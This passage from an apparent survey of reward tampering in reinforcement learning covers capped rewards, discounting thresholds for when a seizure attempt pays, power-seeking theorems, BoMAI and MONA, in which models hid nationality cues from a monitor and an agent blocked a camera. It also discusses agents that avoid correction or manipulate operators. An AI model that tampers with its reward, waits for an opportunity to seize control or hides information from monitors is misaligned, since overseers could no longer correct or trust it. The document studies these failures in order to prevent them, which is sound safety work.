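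The post argues that an agent with capped reward would stop once it had done enough. If its goal were to make 100 paperclips, it would stop at roughly 100. Since it would have no large gains left to pursue, it would have less reason to take extreme measures and little reason to object when people changed its targets.

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) turns these ideas into tests in small grid worlds. In one, an agent loses points for having too little food or too much, so an agent that eats as much as it can will do badly. Another adds a need for water, which food can't replace. Later versions add gold and silver, which the agent can collect without limit. These versions test whether the agent still looks after its bounded needs when an unbounded reward is available, and whether it balances the two metals instead of collecting only one.

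The argument from bounded stakes is sound but limited. If an agent can easily get almost everything it wants by doing what people ask, the p > w condition implies that it should tamper only when doing so is very safe. Capping reward may be one of the easiest improvements available to designers, since it doesn't require them to make tampering impossible.

But a goal the agent can satisfy today may not stay satisfied. The post lists this among its open problems, with the example of a person whose need for novelty is met one day and returns the next. If the agent plans ahead and adds up its penalties over time, any chance of a future shortage lowers its expected score, so it has the same incentive to protect its food supply as Cohen's agent has to protect its camera. An agent that responds only to its current needs would not have this incentive, but it would be poor at tasks that require preparation.

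According to the post, safety goals can have a version of this problem, because an agent with too strong a safety goal might use all the resources in the universe to verify that it was completely safe. The suggested solution is to give safety checks diminishing returns as well. This would make the last small improvements less valuable, though a strict maximiser would still pursue them if they required no trade-offs.

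Whether the agent would accept shutdown depends again on the zero point. The best possible score under squared penalties is 0. If shutdown also counts as 0, a perfectly satisfied agent is indifferent to it, and an agent with any unmet need would prefer it. This supports the claim that homeostatic agents needn't resist shutdown, but it also suggests they might seek it.

A homeostatic agent also has to measure its own needs. In Pihlakas's grid worlds, the agent receives signals about how much food and water its body contains, and the environment calculates penalties from the actual amounts. If an agent could change the recorded amount, it could end its hunger without eating.

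### An agent that could reset its needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested what happens when an agent with a capped, need-based reward has a way to control its own reward. The experiments used two puzzles on small grids. In both, the agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door, then reach a goal (DoorKey) or pick up a ball (KeyCorridor). It receives a task reward of up to 1 for finishing, with a higher reward for finishing faster.

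To help the agent learn, Metoyer added a second reward based on the needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need is a number from 0 to 1 that starts each episode at 0.5, grows steadily, and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The agent's total drive D is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The second reward at each step is the amount by which D has fallen, which is negative if D has risen.

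This puts a cap on the total. Over an episode of T steps, the rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

The terms in the middle cancel. Since D can't be negative, the agent can never collect more than D₀, which is 0.75. The agent gains nothing by letting a need build up and then relieving it, because it loses as much while the need grows as it gets back later. Discounting doesn't help, since the losses come first and so carry slightly more weight. The proof holds for any behaviour, including tampering.

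Metoyer then gave some agents an action that set all three needs to zero. This is tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because it changes the information the program uses to calculate the reward. The agents trained with PPO, a standard RL algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. Each training run used a different random seed, and Metoyer counted a run as solving the puzzle if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes near the end of training.

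| Puzzle | Solved without the reset action | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 71 of 80 runs | 2 of 80 runs |
| KeyCorridor | 20 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 runs |

The agents with the reset action did worse than agents with no need-based reward. In one DoorKey setting, agents with only the task reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the need-based reward raised this to 20, but adding both that reward and the reset action lowered it to 1.

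### A failure of learning

Giving up on the puzzle was not the agents' best policy. An episode in which the agent doesn't solve the puzzle earns no task reward, so its total can't exceed 0.75. Metoyer calculated what an agent could earn by solving the puzzle on 200 layouts of each type. In the settings with the reset action, an agent that pressed it once or twice and also solved the puzzle would earn at least 1.46 on every layout. Trained DoorKey agents averaged about 0.7 on the same layouts.

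The best policy tampers only a little and gains almost nothing from it. In a simplified version of DoorKey where needs grew slowly, pressing the button once was worth only 0.012 more than not pressing it. The agents had good reason under the objective to finish the puzzle, but PPO failed to find the policy that finishes it.

The agents did not end up pressing the button constantly either. In one DoorKey setting they typically pressed it on about 71 per cent of steps early in training, but by the end the agents' choices were close to random in every setting. The DoorKey agents ended up pressing the button on 6 to 27 per cent of steps, depending on the setting, compared with about 14 per cent for a completely random agent. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six.

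Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting almost at random presses the button often enough to keep its needs low, so it already collects most of the available 0.75. The small, frequent rewards from pressing may then obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

Charging the agent for each press solved the problem. These results are from DoorKey, with 20 runs at each price:

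| Cost per press | Runs that solved the puzzle | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% |

In the simplified DoorKey, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty for pressing exceeds about 0.011. A penalty of 0.01 is just below that threshold and did little to help, while 0.1 is well above it. Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 would not be enough. However, the agents in this experiment could not remove the penalty, and an agent that controlled its whole reward process might be able to.

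The cap didn't prevent reward hacking either. When needs grew quickly in DoorKey, some agents without the reset action repeatedly picked up the key and dropped it. At one growth rate, 18 of 20 runs ended this way. This strategy was bad even by the agents' own reward, because their other two needs stayed close to the maximum. In KeyCorridor, agents did something similar early in training, but almost all stopped.

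The experiments are small, covering two simple puzzles and one learning algorithm with mostly the same settings. Metoyer didn't vary the setting that encourages PPO to keep its choices random, which could matter given how random the agents' choices were at the end of training. The best policy was calculated after the experiments and assumes that the agent can see the whole grid, but the trained agents saw only a small area in front of them. Nine of the 23 hypotheses failed. Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments, but readers can't check the dates.

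The experiments also differ from the standing example because the reset action affected only the need-based reward, and an agent could use it and still solve the puzzle. If the agents could have given themselves the task reward too, the best policy might well have been to ignore the puzzle. The results do show that even if a cap removes the incentive to abandon a task, a learning algorithm may not learn to do it.

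### Searching for a safer reward

One possible explanation is that Metoyer had designed a bad need-based reward. In a second paper, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), Metoyer used a computer search to look for a better one. The search adjusted 12 numbers that controlled how strongly four needs affected the reward, how much each event relieved them and how fast they grew back. It tested 240 candidate rewards by training agents with them on DoorKey and another puzzle.

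The reward that Metoyer selected from an evolutionary search was capped at about 0.64 per episode. On a harder version of KeyCorridor not used in the search, agents trained with it averaged a success rate of 46 per cent over the course of training, compared with less than 1 per cent for agents that had only the task reward.

When Metoyer added the free reset action to DoorKey, the average success rate over training fell from 83 per cent to 14 per cent, and only 4 of 20 runs solved the puzzle, down from all 20. Agents with only the task reward had averaged 29 per cent, although that figure comes from a separate set of runs. As before, the agents with the reset action collected nearly all of the capped reward, and late in training they pressed the button less often than a random agent would.

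This makes it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one hand-designed reward. Metoyer also published time-stamped predictions before the search began, which fixes a weakness of the earlier paper. The new study is still not an independent replication, since it had the same author and learning algorithm and tested tampering only in DoorKey.

The search could not select for resistance to the reset action, because the action wasn't available during the search. Metoyer recommends that designers choose a reward in environments that include the exploits they expect. Nobody has yet shown that such a search would find a reward that is both useful and resistant to tampering, and it could only protect against exploits the designers thought to include.

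## Discounting and short horizons

A cap limits what an agent can gain at each step. Designers can also reduce the weight of later rewards by lowering the discount factor or ignoring rewards after a fixed time. In the running example, if the ordinary reward is certain to continue, the discount factor does not affect whether an immediate attempt to tamper is worthwhile. It matters if the ordinary reward might stop or if an attempt needs preparation.

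### Far-sighted agents and small hazards

Working for as long as the reward lasts is worth w/(1−γ(1−h)), which is w times the earlier figure for an agent that receives 1 per step. An immediate attempt to seize the reward process is worth p/(1−γ). The attempt is better when

p > w(1−γ) / (1−γ(1−h)).

As before, the agent gains nothing by waiting, because p never changes.

With w = 0.9 and h = 0.001, the thresholds are:

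| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Chance of success that justifies an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | above 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 10 | above 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 100 | above 0.82 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | above 0.45 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | above 0.08 |

A one-in-a-thousand chance per step of losing its ordinary reward hardly matters to an agent that looks 10 steps ahead. But an agent that looks 10,000 steps ahead expects to lose that reward long before then, so even a small chance of securing its reward permanently is better than continuing to work.

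With an effective horizon of H = 1/(1−γ), the threshold is w/(1 + h(H−1)), so it depends roughly on the hazard h multiplied by the horizon. If developers make an agent's horizon ten times longer, they can keep the threshold about the same by cutting the hazard to its ordinary reward to a tenth. But they could then retire or replace the agent only rarely, and they may want to do so more often.

The lowest thresholds also depend on the assumption that a successful seizure removes the hazard entirely. If a hazard of 0.0001 remained, the threshold at γ = 0.9999 would be 0.16 instead of 0.08. It would never fall below 0.09, however far ahead the agent looked, because as γ approaches 1 the threshold approaches w times the ratio of the remaining hazard to the original one.

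### Preparation and delay

Now remove the hazard again, and suppose an attempt has no chance of success until the agent has spent n steps preparing for it. If the agent earns nothing during those steps, the attempt is worth γⁿ times as much as an immediate one, so it pays only if

p × γⁿ > w.

With γ = 0.99 and n = 100, γⁿ is about 0.37. An agent that earns 0.5 for its work would need p to be above 1.37, which is impossible, so it wouldn't prepare even for a seizure that was certain to succeed. It would accept at most 68 steps of unpaid preparation for a certain success. The limit is 6 steps with γ = 0.9 and 692 with γ = 0.999.

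The result is different if the agent keeps earning w while it prepares. It then collects w for n steps before making the attempt, and the plan beats working forever if

w(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ) + γⁿp/(1−γ) > w/(1−γ).

This simplifies to γⁿ(p − w) > 0, so the condition is again p > w and doesn't depend on the length of the delay. With a hazard, the length of the delay also cancels out, and the threshold is the one in the table.

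Discounting still reduces how much the agent gains from such a plan. Suppose w = 0.5, p = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, so working forever is worth 50. If the agent keeps earning w while it prepares, an attempt after 100 steps of preparation adds about 15 to this, and an attempt after 1,000 steps adds only about 0.002. A strict maximiser would still plan the attempt after 1,000 steps, but an agent that maximises less strictly might not.

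Most real preparation would probably reduce the agent's reward somewhat without ending it. If the agent gives up a fraction c of its pay while it prepares, the condition is

p > w(1 + c(γ⁻ⁿ − 1)).

With w = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, if the agent gives up a tenth of its reward during 100 steps of preparation, the threshold rises only from 0.5 to 0.59. No attempt is worthwhile if the agent gives up more than about 58 per cent.

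Discounting therefore deters preparation that requires giving up reward, but not waiting for a better opportunity to tamper, because the agent earns reward for good behaviour in the meantime. An agent that maintains sensors can also learn how to tamper with them without losing any reward, because its job requires studying them. Designers who rely on a low discount factor would have to make sure that preparing to tamper interferes with earning reward.

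### What Turner and colleagues proved

These thresholds apply to one simple set of rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves more general results about when agents avoid being shut down. The results apply to environments with a finite number of states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and the agent follows an optimal policy.

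Suppose an agent at a junction can enter a shutdown state, where it stays forever, or a corridor that leads to three rooms. It spends one step in the corridor and then stays forever in whichever room it chooses. We draw the reward for each state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of three draws averages 0.75, and the probability that the corridor is the better choice is 0.5 + 0.25γ. When γ = 0, the agent compares only the corridor with the shutdown state, so the chances are even. As γ approaches 1, the corridor is better about three times out of four, or about 99 times out of 100 if it leads to 99 rooms.

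Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. They say an action tends to be optimal if at least as many reassignments favour it as favour the alternative. They therefore don't need to assume that rewards are drawn at random.

One of their results holds for every discount factor. If the options that follow one action contain an exact copy of the options that follow another, then under some further conditions the first action tends to be optimal and to give the agent more power. They define a state's power as the best return available from it, averaged over a range of reward functions. This return leaves out the current state's reward and is rescaled to stay finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay, or move to one other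 state and stay there, has a power of 2/3.

Few environments contain exact copies of this kind. The paper's other main results require less symmetry, but apply only to agents that maximise long-run average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. Such agents tend to end up in larger sets of final states. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a nearby ghost leads to one game-over screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open.

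They prove less for discount factors just below 1. Power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that gives the agent strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. But they don't show that the action also tends to be optimal there, and leave that to future work. More power doesn't guarantee it. In one of their small examples, the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest. Their claim that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture.

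Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. In most real tasks, agents can't observe everything relevant, and learned policies are rarely optimal. The theorems also count reward functions without weighting them by how likely designers are to choose them. A designer could choose one of the exceptions by giving the shutdown state the highest reward.

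Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extended the results from optimal agents to a wide range of other decision-making procedures, which weakens the objection that real agents aren't optimal. The theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They support the idea that a far-sighted agent would care about the hazard, but they don't show that it would respond by tampering with its reward.

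### Average reward and fixed horizons

An agent that maximises average reward doesn't discount future reward, so unrewarded preparation doesn't deter it. If ordinary work carries no hazard, the agent should attempt a seizure when p is above w, even if it first has to prepare for a million unrewarded steps, because a finite number of steps doesn't affect a long-run average. If work carries a constant hazard, any positive chance of a permanently secure reward is better than working forever.

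An average-reward agent also has less reason to hurry. Without a hazard, an attempt now and an attempt in a million steps produce the same long-run average, so the agent might keep putting it off. But with a constant hazard, each step of delay reduces the agent's chance of getting to try.

An agent can also have a fixed horizon, where the next N rewards count equally and later ones don't count at all. Preparation that takes N steps or more is then worthless, however large the eventual reward. This is a firmer limit than discounting, which only shrinks distant rewards, so a plan can still be worthwhile if its rewards are large enough.

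The threshold for an immediate attempt also rises as the end approaches, because the agent has less to lose from a cut-off and so less to gain from preventing one. With w = 0.9 and h = 0.001, the threshold is about 0.57 when 1,000 steps remain and 0.86 when 100 remain.

A fixed horizon needs something to mark its end. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world if it cares only about reward in the next hour. But if a clock signals the end of the hour, the agent might break the clock and keep collecting reward. Breaking the clock may be much easier than taking over the world, so designers should ask how long it would take.

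### When later choices contradict earlier plans

If a horizon of fixed length moves forward each time the agent replans, as it did for the agent that never pressed the button whose reward kept growing, rewards that were once too distant to count begin to count. The agent may then abandon a plan that seemed best a moment ago.

Geometric discounting, the usual kind with a constant γ, avoids this problem. A reward 11 steps away counts γ times as much as one 10 steps away, and the ratio is the same ten steps later, when the first is one step away and the second is due immediately. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), by Lattimore and Hutter, is about when discounting is consistent in this way.

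Suppose instead that the weight on a reward k steps away is 1/(1+k). At one step, the agent could prepare to seize control of its reward by giving up 0.5 of reward at that step, which would raise its reward at the next step by 0.75. Ten steps earlier, the weighted loss is 0.5/11, or 0.045, and the weighted gain is 0.75/12, or 0.063, so the agent plans to prepare. When the step arrives, the weighted loss is 0.5 and the weighted gain is only 0.375, so the agent decides not to prepare.

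The same weights can also lead an agent to tamper when it had planned not to. Suppose a quick form of tampering increases its reward by 0.3 immediately but reduces it by 0.5 at the next step, when its operators find out. Ten steps in advance, the loss outweighs the gain. When the opportunity arrives, the gain counts as 0.3 and the loss as 0.25, so the agent tampers. Operators who could read the agent's plans perfectly beforehand would still wrongly conclude that it was safe.

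An inconsistent objective can give an agent a reason to modify itself. If the agent foresees that it will change its mind, it might try to prevent the change, for example by altering the part of its program that sets the weights.

Non-geometric discounting can be consistent as long as the relative weight of any two future dates stays the same as time passes. For example, designers could give step t a permanent weight of 1/t², counting from when the agent is switched on. The agent would not change its plans merely because time had passed, but it would become more far-sighted with age. At step 1,000, about half of the remaining weight is on rewards more than 1,000 steps away, and by step 1,000,000, about half is on rewards more than 1,000,000 steps away. If the hazard stayed constant, the agent would become more willing to attempt a seizure as it aged, so tests run when it was new could be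 badly misleading about its later behavior.

### Myopic agents

A myopic agent, with γ = 0, would still tamper if it could do so within one step and p was above w. But it would have no reason to prepare for a later attempt or protect its future rewards.

Cohen points out that the assumption of cheap testing can also fail for a myopic agent. In the earlier example with the box and camera, a test loses the agent one step's reward of 0.7 and might then earn it an extra 0.3 at every later step. With discounting, the test is worth making only if

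q × 0.3γ/(1−γ) > 0.7,

where q is the probability the agent gives to the proximal model, on which reward follows the camera's reading. With γ = 0.99, q needs to be above only 0.024. With γ = 0.9, it needs to be above 0.26. At γ = 0.7 or below, the test is never worth making, even if the agent is certain what it would find.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) combines a short horizon with physical isolation. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), tries to maximise only the reward in the current episode. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining steps earn 0.

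Suppose BoMAI could persuade the operator to do something that would eventually give BoMAI control of the world's power stations. The operator could do this only after leaving the room, and by then BoMAI would have received every reward it was designed to maximize. So it has no incentive to seek power outside the room.

BoMAI might still manipulate the operator to get more reward during the episode, since its answers have to convince the operator but don't have to be correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this much less dangerous, because people could keep adjusting the system until its answers were useful. They also think that any threats BoMAI made to the operator about harming the outside world would not be very credible, because it could carry them out only through the operator, who could choose to do nothing after leaving.

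A short horizon doesn't stop an agent from accumulating knowledge. BoMAI tries to maximize reward only in the current episode, but it can learn from all its earlier episodes. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions so that BoMAI can learn from them. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that it needs the mentor less and less.

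#### What the agent has to believe

The sealed room removes BoMAI's incentive to influence the outside world only if BoMAI understands its situation. It might instead believe that its reward is whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later change that number. This belief is the proximal model of reward again, and ordinary experience would not rule it out.

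Cohen and colleagues try to solve this problem by biasing BoMAI towards world models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which BoMAI's actions affect its current rewards through the outside world needs more memory than the true model. They then prove that BoMAI will eventually stop using such models, with a probability that approaches 1 as the bias gets stronger.

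The proof also requires that the true environment is among the models BoMAI considers. This makes BoMAI impossible to run in practice, since it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. The proof further requires that nobody has tampered with BoMAI's computer, and the physical argument requires a room that no information can leave while the door is closed.

The evidence for the assumption about memory is limited. Cohen and colleagues found that, among agents with above-median scores on the leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of RL test environments, those for larger environments used more memory. They describe this as a proof of concept. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that BoMAI is safe before it has learned enough. They argue informally that BoMAI would learn that its reward stops when the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside world to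 make elaborate plans.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a more practical approach called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). It trains a system to maximise only its immediate reward, but part of that reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. For example, the can-collecting robot could earn approval for recharging its battery.

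Under myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), an agent provably has an incentive at each step to control its current reward and approval, but not its later rewards. It could therefore gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. It has no incentive to take an action now that would make the overseer easier to mislead later.

They compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods:

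- In a coding task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received reward for valid, correct tests and for passing them, but not for testing the program thoroughly. With ordinary RL, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. It received more reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate high-quality tests.
- In a loan task, a model rewrote an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it using only the rewritten text. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer. With ordinary RL, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor didn't detect. The MONA model did about as well as it could without using nationality.
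- In a grid game called Camera Dropbox, an agent received reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after the first box. An agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both. The MONA agent did not.

Camera Dropbox is the clearest example of reward tampering, though also the simplest of the three tasks. The language-model tasks had only two steps each. In the coding task, the experimenters told the model that it was a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways. The results show that a short horizon can prevent particular exploits that ordinary RL learns, but they don't show how well a short horizon would work in long, realistic tasks.

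Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon and the quality of the approval in Camera Dropbox. Blocking the camera became more common as the horizon got longer. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, though, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

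#### Where the approval comes from

MONA can fail if the approval depends on what happens after the action. In one version of the loan task, a second, fixed model used each summary to make a decision, and the success of that decision determined the approval. The model in training again learned to convey nationality through its tone. Because the immediate reward now reflected later results, the short horizon no longer protected against the exploit.

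*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the original experiment and compared five ways of producing approval. When a learned model supplied the approval, the agents did not optimise it well. They trained for fewer steps than the roughly one million used in the original experiments, so more training might improve their performance or lead them to tamper again.

The follow-up also discusses how hard it would be to produce good approval in real applications. If an overseer judges scientific experiments by whether the results are statistically significant, the system has an incentive to produce false discoveries. If the overseer checks only whether the system followed the planned procedure, the system may be too restricted to discover anything.

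### What a short horizon gives up

A discount factor that deters an agent from preparing to tamper with its reward also deters it from useful work that is rewarded only later. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step, and 100 steps of research with no reward would raise this to 1 forever without any tampering. An agent with γ = 0.99 would refuse to do the research, for the same reason that it would refuse to spend 100 steps with no reward preparing to seize control of its reward, even if the seizure were certain to succeed.

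MONA's approval lets designers encourage one long-term plan without encouraging the other, but only if the overseer can see that the useful plan is good. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts thought was a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of the move in advance, so a MONA agent would find it difficult or impossible to learn. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking before it did serious harm.

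BoMAI has a similar limitation. It can affect the world only through what its operator learns and then chooses to do, so the operator's understanding limits how useful BoMAI can be.

### The horizon of a trained system

A developer can set the discount factor γ to 0 in a training algorithm and still produce a system that acts over long periods. The discount factor affects which actions the algorithm reinforces, but the trained system's own aims need not match it.

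Cohen suggested on the Hear This Idea podcast that supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict the correct answer for each example, could be seen as a very myopic form of RL. Developers train language models this way to predict the next word, yet the models write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues use this example to explain how myopic training can produce behaviour organised over many steps, though it doesn't show that the models plan to obtain later rewards.

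Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes RL's incentive for exploits that take several steps. A model might still pursue such exploits because of a character it acquired in other training. They also cite Richard Ngo's objection that a system trained myopically could learn to do its own optimisation while it runs.

Conversely, an algorithm with γ = 0.9999 might produce a system with useful habits and no plans at all. The thresholds in this section therefore apply directly only to agents that use γ when they choose their actions. Developers would have to test how far ahead a trained system plans, but a system that was waiting for a better opportunity might look short-sighted until the opportunity came.

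## Designs that maximise something other than the reward signal

An agent with a short horizon still maximises its reward, so it will tamper if it can do so quickly enough. Designers could instead change what the agent maximises, so that it would gain nothing even from tampering that was certain to succeed. They could also keep the reward and limit how hard the agent pursues it.

### Tracing incentives in a diagram

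Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out which designs remove the incentive to tamper. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to make large, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one shape to another means that the first can affect the second. Here are three paths from the example with the magic box and the camera:

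- action → number on the box → camera image → reward
- action → camera image → reward
- action → software that reads the image → reward

An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if it lies on a path from a decision to the reward. The software that computes the reward lies on such a path, so the agent may have a reason to rewrite it. That reason disappears if designers can change the objective so that no path runs through the software. But a path doesn't guarantee an incentive, because the agent would have no reason to change software that already gave the maximum reward in every situation.

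Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering, which need different remedies. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains it. In input tampering, the agent changes the information the program receives, for example by holding a piece of paper in front of a camera.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

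An ordinary reward maximiser scores each future step by the reward program it expects to be running at that step. Under current-reward-function optimisation, it scores every future step by the program that is running now. If Sₜ is the situation at step t and θₜ is the program at that step, an agent planning at step k maximises

ΣR(Sₜ; θₖ) instead of ΣR(Sₜ; θₜ).

Suppose that in the running example the agent seizes the reward process by rewriting the program so that it always returns 1. The current program would give the resulting situations a low score because nobody would be doing the work, so the attempt is not worthwhile even at p = 1.

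Hibbard (2013) gives a human parallel in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He writes that he doesn't become a meth addict because he can predict that he would then stop valuing his health and family, which he values now.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the design with a small grid world in which an agent can push rocks and a diamond into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks. The reward program counts each kind of object in the goal area, multiplies each count by a setting of +1 or −1, and adds the results. By mistake, the initial settings are +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also switch the settings itself by stepping on two special tiles.

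Their grid has two rocks and one diamond. If the goal area has room for all three, the agents end up with these rewards per step:

| Agent | What it does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Sets both values to +1 and gathers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses the present program and allows for later changes to it | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | 2 | −2 |
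| Uses the present program and ignores later changes to it | Walks past the user and gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

Neither agent that uses the present program steps on the special tiles. But the agent that allows for later changes predicts that, once corrected, it would gather the diamond, which its present program scores at −1, so it walks around the user to avoid correction. Although it never tampers with the settings directly, it does worse by the designers' standard than the agent that does.

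The agent that ignores later changes chooses each action as if it would always pursue its present program. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts correction. It also has no reason to seek correction or to protect its program from accidents, so if the user stayed out of its way, it would gather rocks. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two versions depends on whether designers care more about protecting the program or being able to change it. The learning algorithm may partly determine which version results. Q-learning, which values an action by assuming the agent will take the best known actions afterwards, may naturally ignore later changes, while some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may take them into account.

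The agent's incentive to rewrite its reward program can return if the program affects the world in other ways. If others could read the program, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. The design also doesn't correct a badly chosen reward function or prevent input tampering. If the program scores camera images, a picture of a 1 placed in front of the camera would still get full marks from the current program.

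### Learning the intended reward

An agent that never resists correction is useful, but one that expects correction could plan for it. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs for agents that plan this way.

A direct learning agent tries to maximise the intended reward and treats what the user tells it as evidence about that reward. In the grid world, it goes to the user as soon as it can and then gathers the diamond. It gains nothing by forging a message from the user, because the forgery would not change what the user wants. But it does have a reason to get better evidence, which it could do harmlessly or by forcefully interrogating the user.

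The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how the user's messages relate to that reward, and the designers have to specify the relationship. If they tell the agent to take every message at face value, forged messages count as evidence and the agent again has an incentive to forge them. The agent could also wrongly dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

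The other design avoids this by having the agent predict which reward program would now be running if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent then maximises that program's reward. Tampering with the actual program has no effect on the hypothetical one. But the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the hypothetical case, such as one prompted by something the agent has just done.

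Designers could combine these methods by having the agent learn the reward while ignoring future changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could then switch it off without resistance.

### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions to deal with input tampering. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has observed and done, and then computes utility from the model. If the agent covers the camera with paper while the box displays 0.6, its model still contains a box displaying 0.6, along with the paper in front of the camera. The plan therefore has a utility of 0.6, which the paper does not increase.

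Everitt and colleagues test the idea on another version of the grid world, where the agent sees only four tiles at a time. It can visit a special tile to put a fake diamond over part of its view. An agent rewarded for the diamonds it sees covers all four tiles with fakes and walks to the goal area. An agent whose reward depends on its beliefs would gain nothing from the fakes, as long as those beliefs still tracked the real diamonds. There is reason to expect that they would, because the agent can clear its view again and needs to know where the real diamonds are to predict what it would then see.

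For this to work, the reward program has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent represents 90 per cent confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and further training reverses the order. A reward program that still reads the first number would now reward the opposite belief. Designers can build the agent to ignore future changes to its model, as they can for changes to the reward program, but someone still has to keep the program and the model compatible.

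Designers who define utility also face the ambiguity between the distal and proximal hypotheses. In Hibbard's approach, they can't refer directly to the box, because the agent hasn't yet learned a model that contains one. They have to write a description and match it to some structure in the learned model. "The number that tracks how good the world is" fits the box, but in every ordinary situation it fits the camera image equally well. A wrong match would produce an agent that tampers. But because the ambiguity is now in their specification, the designers have some chance of finding the mistake before they run the agent.

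Hibbard accepts that the design needs an accurate model, but replies that a bad model would cause much simpler failures, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is only partly reassuring, because a planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted utility will tend to pick plans its model overrates. Even an uncommon error could therefore matter. The forum post *superintelligence and wireheading* raises a different worry, that an agent with utility defined over the real world might still wirehead if one part of its program became much more capable than the rest.

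### Reward as evidence about utility

Writing down a utility function for something like human happiness is very hard, while giving a reward is easy. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* therefore proposes an agent that starts with a range of candidate utility functions over states of the world and uses its reward to learn which is correct.

On its own, maximising expected utility in this way leads an agent to make exactly the same choices as an ordinary reward maximiser. When the agent receives reward r in state s, it rules out every utility function that doesn't assign r to s, so the state's expected utility always equals the reward received.

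The paper uses a chess example to show how an agent can change its evidence to support a goal that is easier to satisfy. The agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth +1. Both value the neutral position at 0. If the agent loses without tampering with its sensor, its expected utility under its present beliefs is −1/3. If it also fixes the sensor to report 1, it becomes certain of the second function, because only that function assigns 1 to losing, and concludes that it has achieved the maximum utility.

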